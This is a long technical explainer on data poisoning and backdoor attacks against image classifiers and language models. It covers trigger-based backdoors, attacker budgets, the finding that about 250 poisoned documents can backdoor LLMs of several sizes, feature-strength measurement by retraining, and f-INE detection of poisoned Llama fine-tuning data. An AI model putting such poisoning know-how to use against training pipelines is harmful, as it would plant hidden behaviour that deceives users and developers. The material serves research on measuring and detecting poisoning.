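# How Much an Adversary Can Influence a Learning Algorithm Through Its Training Data

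## The learning algorithm, its training data and the attacker

Data poisoning means changing a machine-learning model's behaviour by adding or altering examples in its training data. The attacker needs only a way to get material into the training set, not access to the finished model or the computers that run it. For models trained on text and images from the public web, publishing a page that a data collector later copies may be enough. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated detection signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned image classifiers and large language models. The attacker's influence depends on how many examples the attacker controls and how the training procedure responds to those examples.

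### From a training set to a model output

A learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns a training set into a trained model, including any random choices along the way. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) studies this procedure by holding a single test example z fixed and varying the training set S. Each S then yields one number, which measures how the resulting model does on z. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) writes this number as f(z; S) and calls it the model output. Here z is an input together with its label, such as a photograph and the word "horse".

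Ilyas and colleagues use the margin as f, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They reject the simplest choice, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because it discards the model's confidence and because the linear formulas they later fit to model outputs work poorly for a quantity that takes only two values.

A classifier with three classes scores a photograph of a horse 4.0 for "horse", 2.5 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat". The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, or 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. If a different training set leads to scores of 3.0, 3.4 and 0.5, the margin is −0.4 and the classifier predicts "dog". A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and its size shows how much the scores can shift before the prediction changes. A fall from 1.5 to 0.2 would not affect the model's accuracy, but a much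 smaller further shift would then make the prediction wrong.

"Correct" refers to the label in z, even if a person would label the picture differently. If an attacker pairs the horse photograph with the label "dog", the first set of scores gives a margin of 2.5 − 4.0 = −1.5, and the attacker wants to increase that margin.

Even with S and z fixed, f(z; S) varies from one training run to the next. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists other sources of variation, including random distortions of the training images, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), and small irregularities in low-level numerical software. These software irregularities alone can make the trained models vary as much as new random starting weights would.

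*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the final loss (the model's average prediction error) varied between training runs of a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation was about 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed in every run, 0.0076 when only the weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. Each figure rests on only five runs, so the differences between them mean little, but fixing one source of randomness clearly does not remove most of the spread.

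Loss on single examples can also vary widely between runs even when average loss varies little, and attackers often care about single examples. Picking a good run doesn't help much either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that random seeds that were "lucky" on one set of test data did no better than average on a second. An attack that appears to work in one run may therefore have succeeded partly by chance. The expected output, which is the average of f(z; S) over many runs, is stable.

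### Backdoors and triggers

Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate the best-known form of poisoning with an example that dates back to 2017. An attacker adds a small red square to a small fraction of the training images and labels those images "dog". A model trained on the altered dataset still classifies an ordinary photograph of a horse as a horse, but it classifies the same photograph as a dog when the red square is added. The red square is the trigger, and the behaviour that appears only in its presence is a backdoor. In the altered images, the square goes with the label "dog" whatever else the picture contains, so training strengthens that association as it would any other useful one.

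In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants inputs with the trigger to produce the chosen answer and performance on all other inputs to stay roughly the same. Because performance on ordinary inputs barely changes, a routine accuracy test does not expose the backdoor. In one of Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, the attack altered 1.5% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The resulting model classified 86.6% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 19.9% of the same images with the trigger added.

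Besides patches, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes triggers such as patterns blended across a whole image and natural objects like sunglasses on a face. In text, a trigger can be a word or a phrase. A backdoor requires more of the attacker than other kinds of poisoning because somebody has to present the trigger once the model is in use, though this is easy to do with a public chatbot.

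The red-square attack is a dirty-label attack because its labels are false. A person who looked through the data might notice horses marked "dog". *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines a clean-label attack as one in which the labels stay true and the attacker changes only the inputs. In practice, attackers sometimes can't choose the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service but antivirus software assigns the label.

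An attack is weaker when the attacker leaves the labels unchanged. In Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, with 1.5% of the images poisoned, two dirty-label attacks lowered accuracy on triggered images to 20% and 50%, while a clean-label attack lowered it only to 76%. With 5% poisoned, the clean-label attack lowered it to 42%.

Attacks also differ in how much of the model's behaviour they are meant to change. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to get one input or a handful wrong, such as a particular photograph, and need not change anything else. This is fairly easy for an attacker who controls the labels, so most research on targeted attacks assumes clean labels. A subpopulation attack targets a group, such as all records that share certain attributes, and according to NIST the number of poisoned examples it needs grows in proportion to the size of the group. An availability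 attack, which Cinà and colleagues call indiscriminate, is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy.

An attacker who wants to make a model fail across the board has to corrupt a large share of its training data. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, with two classes. An attacker who flipped labels at random had to flip about 40% of them to do serious damage, and choosing the labels carefully reduced this only to about 30%. Such damage also shows up immediately in ordinary accuracy figures. The number of examples an attacker needs therefore depends on which behaviour the attacker wants to change.

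### What the attacker may do and know

An attacker with no limits could make the algorithm learn anything at all, as Papernot and colleagues point out, so every analysis fixes a budget. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, set out what an attacker with a budget of b examples might do:

- replace up to b examples with arbitrary ones, which keeps the size of the training set the same;
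- change the labels of up to b examples and leave the inputs alone;
- add up to b examples;
- remove up to b examples;
- remove up to b and also add up to b.

Attackers who can replace examples and attackers who can both add and remove them have nearly equal power, because replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another. An attacker who can only add examples is weaker, since all the clean data stays in place. Some analyses also limit how much the attacker may change each example. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats small bounded changes to inputs and labels separately from replacement. A result proved for one of these attackers may not hold for a stronger one.

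The attacker's knowledge also matters. Cinà and colleagues consider whether the attacker knows the clean training data, the model and its training procedure, and the test inputs on which the attack is supposed to work. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, while a black-box attacker has little or none and may at best be able to query the model and see its outputs. In many real cases the attacker has partial knowledge, and usually designs the attack against a substitute model in the hope that it will also work on the real one. White-box attackers are often unrealistic, but a defence that withstands them should also withstand attackers who know less.

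Gao and colleagues also consider whether the attacker knows the algorithm's random choices. Suppose an algorithm picks one of its 100 training examples at random and predicts that example's label for every input. An attacker who knows which example will be picked can control every prediction by relabelling it, while one who must relabel an example before the pick succeeds one time in a hundred. Real training procedures are less extreme, but a guarantee still has to state which of the two attackers it covers.

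### Counts and shares

The size of an attack can be stated as a poison count, the number of poisoned examples, or as a poison share ε, the count divided by the size of the training set. Theoretical work often uses the share. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, each training sample is poisoned with probability ε, so the expected count grows in proportion to the dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues also define the attack size as a fraction of the training set, typically around 1%.

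The choice makes little difference for datasets of similar size, but a great deal for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so larger models saw more text. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table gives this total as a share of the smallest and largest corpora that follow this rule, measured in tokens because documents vary in length. The last row instead starts with the 0.1% share that an earlier poisoning study had assumed.

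| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Poisoned documents needed for a share of 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

The same 250 documents make up a share about 22 times smaller in the larger corpus. If an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents, growing datasets protect models, because the attacker has to produce more text to keep up. If it depends on the count, a larger corpus gives no such protection and may offer more places to insert poisoned text. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for one kind of backdoor at every size they tried, which suggests that the count is what matters in that setting. Neither number is enough to predict an attack's success in general, however, because Clarke, Dubiński and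 colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that the same poisoned examples can have little effect by themselves and a strong one when certain clean examples are added.

### Why the question concerns the algorithm

Gao and colleagues define the risk from poisoning as a property of the learning algorithm, not of any model it produces. An inspector can search a finished model for a backdoor, but the effect of poisoning depends on which models the algorithm would have produced from other training sets, and a single model does not contain that information. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model cannot be poisoned. Another algorithm might return that same model from clean data but a very different one after a single example is changed.

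The quantity of interest is attacker leverage, the change in a chosen behaviour that an attacker gets from a given number of training examples. If S′ is the poisoned version of S, and the behaviour is the model's output on z, leverage is the difference between the expected values of f(z; S′) and f(z; S) over the randomness of training. Khaddaj and colleagues look for backdoors using a version of this idea called feature strength, which is the expected effect of one more training example with a given feature.

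The direct way to measure such effects is to retrain. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned dataset and compared models whose halves happened to contain more poisoned images with models whose halves contained fewer. This measures the actual effects of a real algorithm, up to sampling error, but it averages over random selections of examples, whereas an attacker selects them deliberately. Linear formulas and gradient-based methods estimate the same effects with far less computation per question, and retraining is the way to check their accuracy.

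For simple models, researchers can calculate the effect of poisoned data instead of measuring it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* specifies exactly how clean and poisoned samples arise and derives formulas from those assumptions. The results are exact when the assumptions hold, but only experiments can show how well they describe a large neural network.

A successful poisoning experiment, such as that of Souly and colleagues, sets a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve with a given number of examples. A failed one shows less, since a better attack might have worked. A certificate sets an upper bound by proving that a prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples are tampered with. This covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but only those that use the kind of tampering the certificate assumes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning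 Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* also assumes that the order of the training examples is fixed. An attack may be impossible even where no certificate exists. All of these methods take the attacker's budget as given. Finding out what budget a real outsider has requires studying who can edit or publish the material that ends up in training sets.

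## Defining how strongly a feature affects what is learned

Khaddaj and colleagues define feature strength without mentioning an attacker, because they argue that nobody can tell a trigger from an ordinary pattern without making assumptions about the data. To show this, they pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared. A tennis ball works as a trigger even when nobody has tampered with the training data, since adding one to another photograph makes an ordinary ImageNet model more likely to predict "tennis ball".

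### Features, support and the k-output

A feature φ is a function that returns 1 if an input has a certain property and 0 if it doesn't. For example, one feature might return 1 for every picture that contains cat ears. The function ignores the label, so a picture of a horse with a red square has the red-square feature whether it is labeled "horse" or "dog". The support of the feature, Φ(S), consists of the examples in the training set S for which φ returns 1. For a backdoor trigger, the support includes every poisoned example and any clean example that contains the same pattern.

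The k-output g(k) is the expected model output on examples with the feature when exactly k training examples have it. Written out, with E for an average, it is

g(k) = E over z from Φ(S) [ E over S′ [ f(z; S′), given that |Φ(S′)| = k and z ∉ S′ ] ]

Here S is a fixed pool of examples, and the model trains on S′, a random subset of S. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 images, five of which have a red square and the label "dog", and S′ is a random half of the pool. To find g(2), we pick one of the five as z and consider only the halves that leave out z and contain exactly two of the other four red-square images. Six pairs are possible, and each occurs with many different selections of clean images. We train a model on each of these halves and average the margins on z, which might give 1.4. If the same procedure gives 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 for the other four images, g(2) is the average of the five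 numbers, 1.0.

Because z is drawn from the support, the output is measured on examples that have the feature, using their labels in the pool. In a dirty-label attack those are the attacker's labels, so a high margin means that the attack works. In a clean-label attack a high margin is weaker evidence of success, because the model may classify the poisoned pictures correctly without using the trigger, while the attacker cares about triggered pictures of other classes.

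The random subsets serve the same purpose as random assignment in a medical trial. The clean images in halves with three red-square images don't differ systematically from those in halves with two, so a difference in average output comes from the number of red-square images. The condition |Φ(S′)| = k groups the subsets by that number.

S′ excludes z because neural networks can memorise individual training examples, and a model trained on z might give it a high margin for that reason alone. With z excluded, a high margin has to come from what the model learned from other examples. Excluding z also means that k runs only from 0 to 4 when the support contains five examples.

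### Feature strength in a small case

Feature strength, s(k) = g(k+1) − g(k), is the change from one k-output to the next. The table shows it for five examples with k-outputs of −2, −0.5, 1, 1.6 and 1.7. The last column gives the prediction corresponding to the average margin.

| Training examples with the feature, k | k-output g(k) | Strength s(k) | Prediction on a red-square image |
|---|---|---|---|
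| 0 | −2.0 | 1.5 | not "dog" |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | not "dog" |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | "dog" |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.1 | "dog" |
| 4 | 1.7 | – | "dog" |

The first two red-square images each add 1.5 to the average margin, but only the second changes the prediction, because it raises the average from −0.5 to 1. The third adds 0.6 and the fourth just 0.1, so an attacker who already has three images in the training set gains almost nothing from another. Because these are averages, some images in some training runs may still have negative margins at k = 2.

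The four strengths add up to 3.7, the total rise from −2 to 1.7. Any working backdoor must produce such a rise, since a model trained without poisoned examples should do badly on the attacker's labels and a model trained with them should do well. At least one step must then be as large as the average step, 3.7 ÷ 4, or about 0.93. Khaddaj and colleagues use this reasoning to justify their later assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in a poisoned dataset. Natural features also vary in strength. The researchers expect a picture of a rare dog breed to improve a model's accuracy on that breed quickly, while one more picture containing sky should change very little.

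The same definitions work for a single example z if we skip the outer average. The resulting g(z, k) and s(z, k) show whether one image responds to the trigger more than another. When Khaddaj and colleagues put red squares on 1% of CIFAR-10 and estimated these curves from 100,000 trained models, the output rose with k on the red-square images and stayed flat on clean images.

### What the strength depends on

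A feature's strength depends first on the pool, including the clean examples in it. Clarke and colleagues found that certain clean examples can make the same poison far more effective.

A feature's measured strength also depends on the size of the random subsets used to train the models. In one of Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, the attack poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 of its 50,000 training images. The trigger's measured strength was clearly positive when each model trained on 30% of the pool but essentially zero when each trained on half, even though the attack worked very well. A random 30% contains about 750 poisoned images and a random half about 1,250, so additional poisoned images had probably stopped making much difference by 1,250. A strength near zero can therefore mean either that models do not use the feature or that they have already learned it completely.

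If every subset has the same size, a subset with one more red-square image has one fewer image without a square, so s(k) strictly measures the effect of replacing an image rather than adding one. It would measure the effect of adding one if a separate coin toss decided whether each example entered the subset. The difference hardly matters with 25,000 images per subset, but it could with 20.

Khaddaj and colleagues use the margin as the output and note that the probability of a correct answer, or the loss, would also work. The choice can change the measured strength considerably. Suppose the output in the small case were 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, and every run matched the average. The k-outputs would be 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. All the strength would then be at k = 1, and the first red-square image would seem to have no effect. If the output were the loss, a useful feature would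 have negative strength, because learning it lowers the loss.

Comparing strengths also requires deciding which features to compare. The definition alone allows any yes-or-no function to count as a feature, so for almost any collection of training images, some feature picks out exactly that collection. Most of these functions don't match any property a person would recognise in a picture. Khaddaj and colleagues say that in practice one would restrict φ to a class of valid features, but they don't specify the class.

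### Random examples and chosen ones

An average over random subsets of a fixed pool can greatly understate what an attacker gains by choosing or creating examples. Suppose 1,000 images have some feature, ten of them raise a margin by 0.5 each, and the other 990 have no effect on it. If the effects add up, ten images picked at random raise the margin by 0.05 on average, while an attacker who picks the ten effective images raises it by 5. When the support consists of planted images, feature strength measures the effect of the attack that was carried out, and a better-designed attack with the same number of images could do more.

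Chosen examples can outweigh typical ones even when nobody has tampered with the data. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, study the subset of a given size whose removal changes a result the most. Rugged terrain generally holds back economic development but appears to help it in Africa, and they cite earlier work in which two countries were enough to cancel the estimated effect of geography. For a straight-line fit with one input variable, centred on zero, they have an exact formula. Let xᵢ be the input of point i and rᵢ its residual, the distance between the observed value and the fitted line. Then

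change in slope = (sum of xᵢrᵢ over the removed points) ÷ (sum of xᵢ² over the remaining points).

Each point contributes the product of its input and its residual, so a few points with extreme inputs and large residuals can dominate the sum. Konrad and Kuschnig derive how the largest influence behaves as the dataset grows. If the removed set stays the same size and the inputs or residuals have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, the largest influence follows a Fréchet distribution, under which very large values remain a real possibility. If the removed set grows slowly with the data, the largest influence follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a much thinner tail. Both results concern naturally occurring data. An attacker can invent points more extreme than any in the sample, so an attack can have more influence than the maximum found in clean data.

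### When equal averages hide different risks

Feature strength also averages over the randomness of training. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) object to this in *f-INE* with a case of two training examples suspected of being harmful. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run. Removing the second raises accuracy by 1 point in one run out of ten and changes nothing in the rest. Both removals raise accuracy by 0.1 points on average, so a method that uses only averages treats the two examples as equally harmful.

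Someone who will retrain only once should remove the steady example, since removing the erratic one will probably make no difference. But if they will train 20 models and keep the best, they should remove the erratic one, because the chance that at least one run gains the full point is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Either effect would be hard to see by comparing two ordinary runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* cites a finding that standard CIFAR-10 runs can differ by 1.3 points in test accuracy because of their random seeds alone.

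Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, make the same objection and show that the problem occurs in trained networks. In a small regression task, removing one training point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A different point had the largest effect on the average. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they predicted that removing certain images would reduce the variation between runs with little change in the average, and retraining confirmed this.

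Their remedy is to compare the whole distribution of outputs with and without an example. Depending on the purpose, the comparison can use the difference in means, the difference in variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The difference in means is the most similar to feature strength. Even that difference is hard to measure, because removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution so little that detecting the shift takes many runs.

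### Influence as the difficulty of a test

Panda and colleagues propose a measure called f-influence, in which a tester guesses whether a model's training set contained a certain group of examples. The tester sees a result from one trained model, such as its accuracy or its loss on a test question. The easier the guess, the more influence the examples have.

The tester can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a guess that the examples were missing when they were present, and a miss is a guess that they were present when they were missing. A tester who rarely guesses "missing" will have few false alarms but many misses. The trade-off curve T(a) is the lowest miss rate any test can achieve with a false-alarm rate of at most a. If the examples have no effect, T(a) = 1 − a, which is what blind guessing achieves. If the two distributions of results don't overlap, T(a) = 0.

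Panda and colleagues' two examples show why a whole curve may be necessary. Suppose that ordinary run-to-run variation in accuracy follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best possible tests then have these miss rates:

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate for the steady example | Miss rate for the erratic example |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.7% | 90.7% |
| 50% | 36.9% | 45.0% |

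An occasional jump of a full point stands out from the noise, so a tester who tolerates few false alarms detects the erratic example more often than the steady one, while a tester who tolerates more of them detects the steady example more often. The curves cross, so neither example has more influence at every false-alarm rate.

Trade-off curves of this kind come from *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019), which uses them to limit how much an observer can learn about whether one person's record was in a dataset. That guarantee must hold for every pair of datasets that differ in one record. Panda and colleagues instead describe particular examples in a particular dataset, and give the influence a positive or negative sign to show its direction.

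### The single-number form

Ranking thousands of examples by whole curves would be impractical, so Panda and colleagues reduce each curve to one number, μ. Imagine that the tester sees one draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and must guess whether its mean is 0 or μ. If N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, the trade-off curve is

G(a) = N( N⁻¹(1 − a) − μ ).

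When the results with and without the examples follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, μ is the difference in means divided by that standard deviation. The steady example has a μ of 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.33. A feature strength of 0.6 corresponds to a μ of 0.5 if the output's standard deviation between runs is 1.2. At μ = 0.5, the tester can hold both error rates to about 40%, which is little better than guessing. The tester can hold both to about 7% at μ = 3 and about 0.1% at μ = 6.

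The justification for using a single number is that a model learns through many small updates, each of which reveals a little about whether the examples were present. For curves of the normal form, the values for separate updates combine as μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …), so 10,000 updates with a μ of 0.01 each give √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. Dong and colleagues proved that other curves also approach the normal form when many updates combine, much as the sum of many small random quantities approaches a normal distribution. Panda and colleagues adapt the proof and conclude that influence in machine learning can always be measured by μ alone, so all examples can be ranked by it.

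That conclusion goes further than the theorem. The theorem requires each update to contribute very little, and a few decisive updates early in training could break this condition. It also describes a tester who sees the result of every update. Someone who sees only the finished model has less information and can do no better, so the combined curve limits how easy the guess can be but doesn't determine the shape of the finished model's own curve. Panda and colleagues' conference poster defines f-influence as a bound of this kind, though their paper defines it as an equality.

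In the erratic example, the miss rate corresponds to a μ of about 1.0 at 1% false alarms but about 0.13 at 50%, so no single μ fits both. If final accuracy can behave this way, the ordering problem that motivated f-influence remains, and someone still has to decide which false-alarm rate matters.

### Estimating influence from one run

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with the examples and hundreds without. The f-INE procedure replaces them with readings taken during a single run on the full dataset:

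1. At regular points in training, compute the gradient of the loss on a test question, meaning how fast the loss changes as each of the model's weights changes.
2. Compare it with the gradients of a random batch of training examples plus the examples under study. The comparison is a dot product, and a positive value means that an update on this batch would lower the loss on the test question.
3. Repeat the comparison with a random batch that leaves the examples out.
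4. Subtract readings from a second model trained alongside the first, so that successive readings are less closely related.
5. At the end, try many thresholds for telling the readings "with" from the readings "without", convert each pair of error rates into a μ, and keep the largest in magnitude.

The scores estimate influence per update rather than over all of training. For a fixed number of similar updates, the combination rule multiplies every example's score by the same factor, so their ranking should stay the same.

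The procedure takes much less compute than repeated retraining, but it measures something different from the definition. Both sets of readings come from models that trained on the examples, so there is no comparison with a model that trained without them. The procedure also uses variation between moments in one run in place of variation between runs. Keeping the largest μ favours examples with rare, large effects, like the erratic one. With only 100 or so readings, it will also push scores away from zero even when the two distributions are the same.

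f-INE's scores are stable across training runs. Panda and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with different random seeds and measured how much the sets of examples each method selected overlapped between runs, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was 0.938 for f-INE, compared with 0.736 for TRAK, 0.567 for influence functions and 0.564 for TracIn, three established methods that also rely on gradients.

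However, f-INE's stability did not clearly make it more accurate. When Panda and colleagues gave 20% of the MNIST images wrong labels and ranked the images by influence, f-INE was only 0.05% better at finding the mislabelled ones than TracIn, which sums gradient comparisons throughout training. It beat influence functions by 3.83% and TRAK by 13.85%.

### Finding poisoned instructions

Panda and colleagues also tested f-INE on poisoned training data for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. They started from LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with good answers, and added 100 instructions with subtly negative answers from an earlier poisoning study, 50 about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. Compared with a model trained on clean LIMA, the model trained on the mixture gave 40% more negative answers to test questions about Biden and 60% more to questions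 about abortion. These figures are rough because there were only ten test questions on each topic.

They then ranked the training examples by their influence on those test questions, using gradients from 100 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) in each of three training runs. They compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models, which averages the gradient comparisons. For Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained over 30 of the 50 poisoned instructions (more than 60%). LESS's top 20% contained 22 (44%), and a random ranking's would contain about 10. f-INE also did better on abortion. But deleting the top 20% of f-INE's ranking would remove more than 200 training examples, most of them clean, and still leave many of the poisoned ones.

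Across the three runs, f-INE's scores varied 64% less than those of LESS. Variation was measured as the standard deviation of each example's score divided by the absolute value of its mean, a ratio that becomes very large when the mean is close to zero. Averaged scores are often close to zero, but keeping the largest μ rarely produces such scores, so part of f-INE's advantage may come from the choice of measure.

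Panda and colleagues attribute f-INE's better results to its use of the whole distribution. Their example is a poisoned instruction that asks for a story about Biden's childhood. f-INE gave it a score of 2.64 and placed it in the top 10%, while LESS gave it 0.04 and ranked it much lower. The readings with and without the instruction had almost the same mean, but those without it had a long tail that the others lacked, so the instruction's own gradient did not produce the tail. The high score could reflect the poisoning or a chance difference between the batches, and retraining the model many times without that instruction would show which.

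## Direct measurement by retraining thousands of models

Feature strength is a difference between averages over training runs, so the most direct way to measure it is to do the runs. Khaddaj and colleagues did this for the red squares they planted in 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They labeled those images as a single class and trained 100,000 copies of ResNet-9, a small image classifier, each on a random half of the data.

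### From training runs to a curve

For each run, the researchers counted the red-square images in its half of the data. They estimated g(z, k) by averaging the margins on z over the runs that had exactly k red-square images and left out z:

g(z, k) ≈ (sum of f(z; Sᵢ) over those runs) ÷ N(z, k)

Here Sᵢ is the half used in run i, and N(z, k) is the number of runs that qualify. Averaging g(z, k) over the 500 red-square images gives the curve g(k). The same 100,000 models can be used for every image, because measuring the margin on another image only requires running the existing models on it.

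The margins rose steadily with k on the red-square images and stayed flat on clean ones. The flat curves rule out the possibility that the poisoned examples made the models favour the attacker's class for every picture, because the margins on clean images from the other nine classes would then have fallen. Khaddaj and colleagues plotted the same curves for five poisoned and five clean images in each of eight further experiments, which included clean-label attacks. The pattern recurred, though in one experiment only after they changed the size of the subsets.

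### Which counts the runs cover

Khaddaj and colleagues do not report how many runs had each value of k, but the counts follow from the design. The figures here and in the next two subsections are independent calculations, not results from their paper.

A random half of the pool contains 250 of the 500 poisoned images on average. The variance is 25,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (25,000 ÷ 49,999), or about 124, so the standard deviation is 11.1. The last factor corrects for drawing without replacement. The distribution is close to normal, so the share of runs with exactly 250 poisoned images is about 1 ÷ (11.1 × √(2π)), or 3.6%. Half of those runs leave out any given poisoned image.

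In the table, σ is the standard deviation of one image's margin across runs with the same k. The standard error of an average is σ divided by the square root of the number of runs.

| Poisoned images in the run, k | Expected runs out of 100,000 | Of these, runs that leave out z | Standard error of g(z, k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3,586 | 1,793 | 0.02σ |
| 240 | 2,394 | 1,245 | 0.03σ |
| 225 | 287 | 158 | 0.08σ |
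| 210 | 6 | 3 | 0.6σ |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |

The probability that a run has 200 or fewer poisoned images is about four in a million, so 100,000 runs will probably include no such run. All but about four of the runs should have between 205 and 295. The probability of a run with no poisoned images is below 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. These runs therefore cannot measure g(0), which is needed to calculate the attack's total effect, g(499) − g(0). (The count stops at 499 because it excludes z.) They measure the slope over about 90 of the 499 steps.

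### The error in one estimated strength

Even in the middle of this range, a single step is hard to measure. The strength at k = 250 is the difference between two averages, one over about 1,793 runs and the other over about 1,778. For one image, its standard error is

σ × √(1/1,793 + 1/1,778) ≈ 0.033σ.

Suppose σ is 1 and the attack raises the margin by 10 in total. The average strength is then 10 ÷ 499, or about 0.02, which is smaller than the standard error. Reducing the error to a fifth of that strength would take about seven million runs.

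Averaging over all 500 poisoned images reduces the error, but perhaps not by much. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that all test images share the same training runs, so their errors are correlated. If the errors were independent, the standard error would fall to about 0.0015σ. If instead a run that learned the trigger unusually well had margins that were higher by the same amount on every triggered image, the standard error would fall only to 0.024σ.

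A better method is to fit a straight line through the margins at all values of k. About 50,000 runs leave out a given image, so the standard error of the slope is σ ÷ (√50,000 × 11.1), or about 0.0004σ, roughly 80 times smaller than the error for a single step. Khaddaj and colleagues also estimated strength as a rate of change. The gain in precision depends on the curve being nearly straight between about k = 205 and k = 295, and the slope does not describe the curve's shape outside that range.

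Much of σ comes from the randomness of training. Vary and colleagues trained ResNet-9 on 300 random halves of the unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, 40 times on each half. For the median test image, the variance between runs on the same half was 3.43 times the variance that came from the choice of half. Khaddaj and colleagues' design, with a new random half for every run, is the efficient choice for estimating an average. A new half is always at least as good as another run on the same half, because it averages out both sources of variation. With Vary and colleagues' ratio, spreading the same number of runs over a fifth as many halves would multiply the variance of the average by (5 + 3.43) ÷ (1 + 3.43), or 1.9.

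### Sampling schemes that reach small counts

Lowering the subsampling share q, the fraction of the pool that each run uses, reduces the number of poisoned images in each run. At q = 10%, a run contains 50 poisoned images on average, with a standard deviation of 6.7, so runs with none would still almost never occur. For even 1% of runs to contain no poisoned images, each would have to train on only about 460 images, too few for a useful classifier.

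Smaller subsets take less time to train on. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 models on subsets containing half the data and 1.5 million on subsets containing a tenth, so the total number of training images was the same for both groups.

In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) draw a new inclusion probability for each run and include each example independently with that probability, because nobody knows in advance at which subset sizes an example will matter. In one experiment, 50 of about 50,000 CIFAR-10 images carried a trigger. The models' score for the attacker's label on a triggered test image rose from near zero for very small subsets to near one for large ones. Most of the rise came between 10% and 50% of the data, or about 5 to 25 poisoned images. Removing up to half of the data at random had no effect.

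Lin and colleagues average the effect of adding an example over subsets of different sizes. If the inclusion probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this average equals the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The average captures effects that sampling a fixed share of the data would miss, but it does not show how many poisoned examples are present when they occur. The clean data also grows along with the poisoned data, so a change between small and large subsets is not due to the poison alone.

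An experimenter who knows which images are poisoned can avoid this problem by setting k directly. For each run, they pick k poisoned images at random and fill the remaining places with random clean ones. Random halves that contain k poisoned images have the same composition, so both methods estimate the same g(k). With 400 runs at k = 0 and 400 at k = 250, the standard error of the estimated rise in g for one image would be about 0.09σ. These 800 runs would measure most or all of the effect of a backdoor that takes hold early, which 100,000 random halves cannot do. Khaddaj and colleagues needed random halves because they also used the same models in a method for finding poisoned images, and someone using that method does not know which images to hold back.

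### When the curve levels off

Experiment 2, the dirty-label attack on 5% of CIFAR-10, was the exception among Khaddaj and colleagues' eight experiments. Its trigger had a clearly positive strength at q = 30% but almost none at 50%. Even so, models trained on the full poisoned dataset gave the attacker's label to 96.4% of triggered images. Their accuracy on triggered images was 12.9%, close to the 10% they would score by giving every image the attacker's label, since a tenth of the images really belong to that class.

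The researchers noticed the problem because the strength estimates barely separated poisoned images from clean ones in this experiment but separated them well in the other seven. They then plotted the margins against k, found flat curves, and switched to the smaller subsets.

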